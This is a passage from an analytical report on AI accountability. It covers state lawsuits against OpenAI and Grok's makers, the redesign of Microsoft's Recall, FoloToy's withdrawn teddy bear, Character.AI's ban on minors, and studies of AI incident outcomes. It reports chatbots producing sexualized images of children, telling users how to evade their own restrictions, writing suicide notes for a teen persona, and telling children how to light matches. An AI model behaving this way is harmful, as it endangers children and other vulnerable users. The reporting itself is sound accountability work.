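State governments, meanwhile, have begun to use critics' findings against companies. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing the company's web page on parental controls and responds "Not so" in its first numbered paragraph.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also criticize OpenAI for giving its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and for failing to keep a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. The eight states have the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits do not represent eight separate investigations. But the states filed in eight different courts, and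 each case is a separate chance to get documents from OpenAI.

Oregon sued on November 17 under its consumer protection law. It is seeking $2.035 billion in Multnomah County Circuit Court, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Consumer protection law suits this kind of case because the state can focus on what OpenAI told the public. As OPB reports, Oregon alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing that it lacked adequate protections. The state makes some narrower allegations that are easier to test:

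- OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's consent but often fails to confirm it.
- Teenagers can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens.
- ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a young user asked about subjects such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

CCDH says *Fake Friend* is helping Oregon's case, according to Newsroom America. Oregon's announcement is less specific, referring to "multiple studies" of harmful messages about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. *Fake Friend* covered all three subjects. The announcement also mentions suicide notes, which ChatGPT had written for the girl CCDH invented. But CCDH has an interest in presenting its work as influential, and its statement does not show how much of the case depends on *Fake Friend*.

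*Fake Friend* cannot support the allegations about ChatGPT for Teens, because CCDH published it a year before OpenAI launched that version. The claim about missing alerts is closer to what the Youth AI Safety Institute reported in October 2026. If Oregon relies on that test, it will face the same question about how long the accounts had been linked. OpenAI may have to produce the logs needed to answer it.

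The older report may be more useful for showing what OpenAI knew. Oregon calls the violations "willful", which is easier to prove if the state can show that OpenAI had seen a public description of the problem. The Associated Press presented CCDH's findings to OpenAI in August 2025, and the company replied. Whether the true failure rate was 41 or 66 percent hardly matters for this purpose.

Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that the suit arose from cases across the country, not from a particular incident in Oregon. The state therefore needs outside research more than a family suing over one death does, because the family's main evidence is the chat log. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Oregon's suit. After the earlier state suits, it pointed to safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders, and said it would keep adding them.

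### Oregon and Virginia on Grok

Six days later, Oregon and Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits over Grok against SpaceX, X and the company formerly called xAI. CCDH's role is much clearer in these suits, since The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the states cite its estimates of about three million sexualized images, including 23,000 of children.

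The states say the companies falsely claimed to have tools to stop Grok from making sexual images of children, or of anyone without consent, and falsely claimed to have a "zero tolerance" policy for child sexual exploitation. The states also dispute Musk's assurances that Grok can no longer make such images. They allege that it still can, and that its responses even include instructions for getting around its own restrictions. A few documented examples would be enough to prove both allegations.

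CCDH's figure of three million images is weaker evidence than the states suggest, because CCDH included images of people in swimwear and did not measure consent. According to The Record, the states also say that Grok made the images in eight days, but CCDH's sample covered about eleven. Using eight days raises the daily average from about 270,000 to 375,000. The mistake could be the states' or the reporter's, but a defendant's lawyers look for errors like this.

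The evidence on "zero tolerance" is more direct. Of the 101 images of children that CCDH found, almost 30 percent were still available on X a week or more after someone flagged them. A court would need to know who flagged them and whether X received the report. It would also need to look at the images, because CCDH's definition of "sexualized" is broader than the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. But even a few illegal images that X knew about and left up would contradict the policy, whatever the total on the platform.

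Virginia's lawyers also made a claim about motive. They wrote that the companies had stripped out standard safeguards to attract users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", as quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Rayfield made the same charge in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), pointing to the companies' promotion of a "spicy mode". A count of images cannot prove motive. The marketing is decent evidence that the companies wanted Grok to produce nudity, but not that they wanted it to undress strangers or children. Virginia also cites their description of Grok as having a "rebellious streak", which is weaker evidence. The states will need internal messages like the ones New Mexico obtained from Meta.

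Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*), so the amount at stake depends on how a court counts violations. The penalty would be trivial if the court counted each misleading statement as one violation, but it could reach $2.5 billion if the court counted one for each of a million Virginians who used X. Both states have also asked for court orders against the practices they describe, which could force a change in Grok even if the penalty were small. The companies did not immediately respond to the suits.

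## Did criticism change products? Case histories and incident counts

If a judge orders the companies behind Grok to change it, the order will record who asked for the change and why. Companies make most changes without an order and seldom explain them fully. A critic deserves credit for such a change if the company would otherwise not have made it, or would have made it later or in a weaker form. Nobody can observe what the company would have done otherwise, but four kinds of evidence help:

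- The change came soon after the criticism.
- It fixes the fault that the critic reported.
- The company, or one of its internal documents, gives the criticism as a reason.
- No other pressure explains the change better.

Timing is stronger evidence that criticism caused a change when the change is specific. Suppose a company was going to fix a particular fault within a year anyway, with every day equally likely. The chance that the fix would come in the two weeks after a critic's report is about 4 percent (14 days out of 365), so coincidence would be a poor explanation if it did. But if the company announces some safety improvement every month, the chance that one comes in those two weeks is nearly half. Critics also tend to publish when lawyers, reporters and regulators are already looking at the same product, so a fix that follows a report may be a response to them.

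A company's own explanation for a change may also be unreliable, because the company may thank "customers" to avoid admitting that a critic was right, or thank a critic to look responsive. Even when a company gives in to pressure from a regulator, a critic helped cause the change if the regulator acted because of the critic's report.

Meta deleted its rules on romance with children after questions from Reuters, which makes it a strong case by these tests. X's restrictions on Grok are a weaker case because governments were already investigating. Whether a change lasted is a separate question, since a company can withdraw a product during a scandal and sell it again a few weeks later.

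### Microsoft's Recall

On May 20, 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of personal computers. It takes a screenshot every few seconds so that the user can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to offer a preview from June 18 to everyone who bought one of the new computers.

Researchers who tried an early version of Microsoft's Recall found that it protected its data badly. According to Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024), Recall kept a large plain-text database of the user's activity that was trivially easy to steal. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher, released TotalRecall, a program that extracted the contents. SC Media reports that James Forshaw of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, found that a program could read the database without administrator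 rights. Malware that a user installed by accident could therefore copy a searchable history of what had been on the screen.

Microsoft changed Recall's design on June 7, 18 days after announcing the feature. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) lists the changes. Recall would stay off unless users turned it on. To use it, they would have to enroll in Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the computer would decrypt Recall's screenshots only after such a check. Microsoft had also encrypted the search database. On June 13, five days before the planned release, it limited the preview to volunteers who test early versions of Windows.

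The encryption closely matches the researchers' finding. Leaving Recall off by default answers a broader complaint from the many people who did not want such a feature at all. Krebs on Security (2024) describes a "torrent of negative feedback" and experts who compared Recall to a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. People could make that complaint without a technical test, so the researchers deserve less credit for this change.

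Microsoft attributed the changes to "customer feedback" and did not name any researcher. But the same post said that Recall had not yet reached customers, so they could have disliked the idea from the announcement but were very unlikely to have found the unencrypted database. According to The Record, Microsoft did not respond to follow-up questions about the researchers' work.

Microsoft also faced other pressures. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Windows' Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns* (2024) mentions regulatory scrutiny in the UK, which might explain the new default but is a less likely reason to encrypt one particular database. Microsoft also cited a company-wide security program, but it had promoted that program on May 3, before it announced Recall, and the fault still occurred. The researchers very likely prompted the encryption and probably much of the delay.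 Microsoft could also make these changes fairly easily because no customers depended on Recall yet.

The changes lasted but did not end the dispute. Recall reached owners of the new computers in April 2025, ten months late and still off by default, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026). By then Microsoft had redesigned Recall's storage. In September 2024 the company described it as a "locked box" that opens only with the user's permission through Windows Hello, according to PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*. Hagenah tested this safety claim in 2026 with a new program, TotalRecall Reloaded.

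Hagenah concluded that "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early". The stored data was now well protected, but malware running in an ordinary user's account could copy the pictures as they passed through the computer's memory. Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Hagenah and Microsoft disagree about whether Recall should protect users from software already running in their own accounts. A buyer who had read only the words "locked box" would probably expect it to. The 2024 criticism therefore got the reported fault fixed, but malware could still steal someone's screen history, which was the danger that had made the fault serious.

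### FoloToy's teddy bear

In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organization, published tests of four AI toys. The worst was Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Combs (2025) reports that the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. The tests don't show how often this happens, but few parents would want a toy that could do it at all.

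Futurism reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw Kumma, then suspended sales of its whole range. By November 19 its chief executive, Larry Wang, had told CNN that the company had withdrawn the toys after PIRG raised concerns and was conducting an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OpenAI meanwhile cut off FoloToy's access to its models, and OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI saying it had suspended the company "for violating our policies".

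The link between outside criticism and FoloToy's decision to suspend sales is unusually clear. FoloToy told PIRG that it had done so after "the concerns raised in your report", according to AFP. The company's *Building AI Toys for Families* later said that the pause "was not a regulatory requirement" but a choice. Political pressure came too late to explain the pause, since senators first sent FoloToy questions on December 16, about a month after it began, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026).

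Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* suggests that FoloToy's reasons may have been more complicated, because OpenAI had revoked its access. Losing the model that generated its toys' answers could explain why FoloToy widened the suspension from one toy to all of them, if the others also used OpenAI's models. But OpenAI acted after PIRG's report, so its decision was also an effect of the criticism rather than a competing explanation. Critics of a small company that rents its model may get a faster result by persuading the supplier than by persuading the company's customers.

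The withdrawal was brief. After FoloToy announced the suspension, AFP checked the company's website and found Kumma still on sale for $99, so sales had either never fully stopped or already resumed. According to the site, the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. By the end of the month FoloToy had announced that it was gradually restoring sales after "a rigorous review", so its company-wide audit can have taken at most a couple of weeks.

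The bear may have improved. FoloToy says it strengthened its content rules and tightened topic limits, and that PIRG tested Kumma again and found it "better behaved". The company chose that phrase from PIRG's findings, and the phrase doesn't show how many trials PIRG ran or how many the toy failed. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* describes a less reassuring result that PIRG published in December. Kumma defined "kink" and explained how to light a match, though it added that matches were for grown-ups. According to the article, the bear was running on GPT-4o mini, and it is unclear whether PIRG got those answers before or after FoloToy's changes. If they came afterward, FoloToy had not fixed one of the main faults described in the original report.

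FoloToy also changed the model at about the same time as it changed its safety rules, so better behavior might come from either. To separate the two, a tester could put the same questions to one model with the new rules switched on and off. FoloToy says users cannot modify the protections, so only the company can run this test.

PIRG had less success in changing how AI companies supervise their customers. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, welcomed the withdrawal but said that AI toys were "still practically unregulated". In March 2026, Futurism reported PIRG's finding that leading AI companies were doing little to police how developers used their models, so children's toys could run on models meant for adults. OpenAI had enforced its policy against a company that PIRG named, which is much easier than finding other violators without outside help.

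### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI made a much larger change. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit.

In September 2025 the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative published a test of Character.AI in which adults spent 50 hours in conversation using accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. Common Sense Media had gone further in April, when it recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Character.AI's action fits that recommendation better than it fits the test results, which the company could have addressed with better filters.

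But the company was under heavy legal pressure as well:

| Date | Pressure on Character.AI |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots |
| May 2025 | A federal judge allows most of Garcia's case to proceed |
| September 2025 | More families sue; the Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies, including Character.AI, to provide information about companion chatbots |
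| October 13, 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, to take effect in January |
| October 28, 2025 | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |

In its announcement, Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, including how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if content controls worked perfectly. That concern explains why the company removed the feature instead of adjusting the filters. It did not credit the lawsuits, but a defendant has good reason not to, because the plaintiffs could treat such a statement as an admission.

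The timing does not show which of these causes led to the decision. The Senate bill appeared only a day before the announcement, and Character.AI must have planned the change for longer than that, although it may have known the bill was coming. The Garcia suit was already a year old. Legal and regulatory pressure together best explain the decision. The campaigners' test may have contributed through the news coverage that the company mentioned, but no public evidence shows how much. The company also gave up less than it might seem, since fewer than a tenth of its users had said they were under 18.

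In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so executives will not explain the decision at trial in those cases. Internal documents might have shown which pressure mattered most.

Whether the ban works depends on how well the company can tell who is under 18. A tester could adapt the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT's age prediction and record how long open-ended chat remained available. Meta's contractors may already have useful evidence, because their project was still active five months after the ban took effect.

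### Outcomes of 1,060 incidents

These three cases are well known partly because the companies acted. To find out how often companies change anything, researchers have used databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports.

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, coded the aftermath of all 1,060 complete incidents that one such database, the AIAAIC repository, had received before December 2024. They looked for ten kinds of action, and one incident can count toward several of them:

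| What happened after the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Those responsible made a public statement | 541 | 51% |
| Someone formally investigated | 357 | 34% |
| Someone began legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Someone removed content or recalled a product | 121 | 11% |
| Those responsible faced a fine, charge, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Someone changed the AI system's design | 112 | 11% |
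| The public protested, for example online or by petition | 95 | 9% |
| A government or organization changed a law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Victims received compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Someone discontinued a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

Companies talk about incidents much more often than they are known to act on them. The 541 statements include denials and excuses as well as apologies. Design changes and discontinuations, the outcomes closest to what critics of a product usually want, are known in at most 159 incidents, or 15 percent.

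Xiao and colleagues give the share of incidents with some kind of "reform" as 28 percent in one place and 22 percent in another. Design changes, discontinuations and new laws or policies account for at most 238 incidents, or 22 percent, so the higher figure must also include recalls and content removal. Deleting one offensive video does not reform a product, so 28 percent overstates how often an incident led to a change that might prevent the next one.

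The coding itself adds uncertainty. Coding every incident by hand was impractical, so Xiao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to code each one from its summary and the linked news articles. The model first listed who had done what, then judged whether each kind of action had occurred and supplied the evidence. Three people checked 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of action, half of them positive examples and half negative. The model's coding matched the human coders' 87 percent of the time on whether an action had occurred and 79 percent of the time on who had taken it.

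The 87 percent accuracy was measured on samples in which half the incidents were positive examples, so it does not carry over to an outcome as rare as discontinuation. If the model had wrongly reported a discontinuation in 13 percent of the incidents that had none, it would have produced more than 130 false reports. It reported only 47 discontinuations in total, so its error rate on those incidents must be much lower. Even a 2 percent error rate, however, would produce about 20 false reports, more than two-fifths of the 47.

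The check suggests that some of the 47 are false. The model made three errors in the 20 incidents it coded for discontinuation. If the ten positive examples were incidents that the model had flagged, the published scores are possible only if the human coders confirmed seven of them and found no discontinuations among the other ten. At that rate, about 33 of the 47 would be real, or 3 percent of all incidents. But ten is a very small sample, so the true share of flagged incidents that are real could be from about 35 to 93 percent, which would leave between 16 and 44 real discontinuations.

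For design changes, the same reasoning suggests the opposite error, an undercount. The coders again confirmed seven of the ten incidents the model had flagged, but they also found one design change among the ten it had not. If the model missed one in ten across all 948 unflagged incidents, it overlooked about 95 design changes, nearly as many as the 112 it flagged. One missed case is too few to support that estimate, but it does show that the true share could easily be higher than 11 percent.

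Relying on news articles is another limitation. Reporters often cover a scandal and then move on, so the linked articles may not mention a fix the company makes six months later. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed changes that organizations did not disclose.

### Official responses and abandoned algorithms

A second study found far fewer responses because it set a stricter standard. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed 962 incidents from another collection, the AI Incident Database. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response, meaning a direct public acknowledgment from whoever built or used the system. They had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read these and found that only five met the definition. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and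 others, or comments a company gave when a journalist or regulator asked.

This result differs from the 51 percent in Xiao and colleagues' study mostly because the two studies define responses differently. A denial sent to a reporter counts as a statement in one study but not as an official response in the other. The tagging also began only in 2023 and depends on what people submit to the database. The five genuine responses, which are informative mainly for their content, include Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and Google's admission that Gemini had produced inaccurate historical pictures. In all five, the companies said they intended to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

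Richards and colleagues also argue that a response is no more likely when there is an identifiable culprit. Incidents in which one organization had both built and used the system made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of the incidents with tagged responses. With 48 incidents, a gap of that size could be due to chance. Most of the tags also record other people's reactions, so the comparison is better evidence of what the public responds to than of what companies do.

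*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines why organizations abandon algorithms, the rarest outcome of criticism. It covers 40 algorithms that critics wanted abandoned, including chatbots, facial recognition and software that allocates welfare benefits. Organizations abandoned 24 of them, mostly by choice rather than because a court or a new law required it.

Publicity seemed to matter a great deal. Owners were more likely to respond when criticism spread widely online or in the press, and less likely to abandon a system when they handled a complaint privately. For example, Oregon officials halted a four-year project to predict child abuse two weeks after the Associated Press ran a story. A US senator contacted the department in between, which links the story to the decision. Lawsuits could defeat owners who refused to cooperate, but took years. Lawyers for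 people in Idaho whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts.

The type of system mattered too. Organizations dropped consumer products faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them, because users could see a consumer product fail. Organizations also found it easier to drop a standalone chatbot than an algorithm that other work depended on. The cases of FoloToy and Recall fit this pattern, since FoloToy could stop selling a bear overnight and Microsoft could postpone a feature that nobody yet relied on.

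Some abandoned systems came back. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, but its maker then renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. Another company later acquired some of Geolitica's technology.

Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 cases for variety of use and for enough public information to build a timeline, not at random, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns. The role of publicity is also less certain than the sample suggests, because a quiet complaint that persuaded a company to drop a system would be much less likely to be included. The researchers could not see all the motives either, and they suspect that some organizations acted because of shareholders or financial forecasts that never became public.

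### The missing comparison group

None of these studies can measure the effect of criticism, however accurately the researchers code the incidents. If reporters wrote about 100 of 1,000 faulty AI products and companies fixed 30 of those 100, a database built from news reports would have a reform rate of 30 percent. The database would be the same whether companies fixed 270 of the 900 unreported faults or none of them. If they fixed 270, the rate was 30 percent with or without publicity, so publicity made no difference. If they fixed none, publicity may have caused all 30 fixes.

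Publicized faults probably also differ from unpublicized ones. A severe fault attracts more reporters and gives the company more reason to act, so press coverage and company action can occur together even if the coverage has no influence. Sometimes an incident enters the database because the company acted, as when a carmaker's recall makes the news. Comparing the 95 incidents that provoked public protest with the other 965 would not solve the problem, because nearly all of the 965 received some publicity too.

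Economists have found better comparisons in other industries. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about workplaces whose safety fines exceeded a cutoff of roughly $40,000. A workplace fined slightly more than the cutoff is much like one fined slightly less, except that only the first gets a press release. Matthew Johnson used this similarity in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) and found that after a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. A single release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

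This is good evidence that public shaming can change how companies behave, but it may not transfer to AI. The press releases described violations that government inspectors had found and fined. PIRG and the Center for Countering Digital Hate cannot fine anyone, and companies can dispute their tests.

The result also shows that publicity can affect companies that nobody has named. A study of only the named company would miss this, and one that uses its competitors as the comparison group would underestimate the effect of publicity. The repeat of Gender Shades may have underestimated it this way, because it compared three named companies with two that the first audit had not named.

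Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, as research on restaurant hygiene grades shows. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the data and attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak in southern California that had raised the earlier figures. Criticism of AI products often peaks when a problem is at its worst, so some improvement may follow even if the company does nothing.

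A study like the one on workplace fines would work better with AI toys and companion apps than with the leading chatbots, because there are many more toys and apps to compare. A group such as PIRG could run the same test on 100 products, name all those that failed more than a set share of the trials, and retest all 100 three months later. If products just over the cutoff improved much more than those just under it, publicity would be the likely reason. The group could still warn people about a dangerous toy, but it would have to choose the cutoff before seeing the results.
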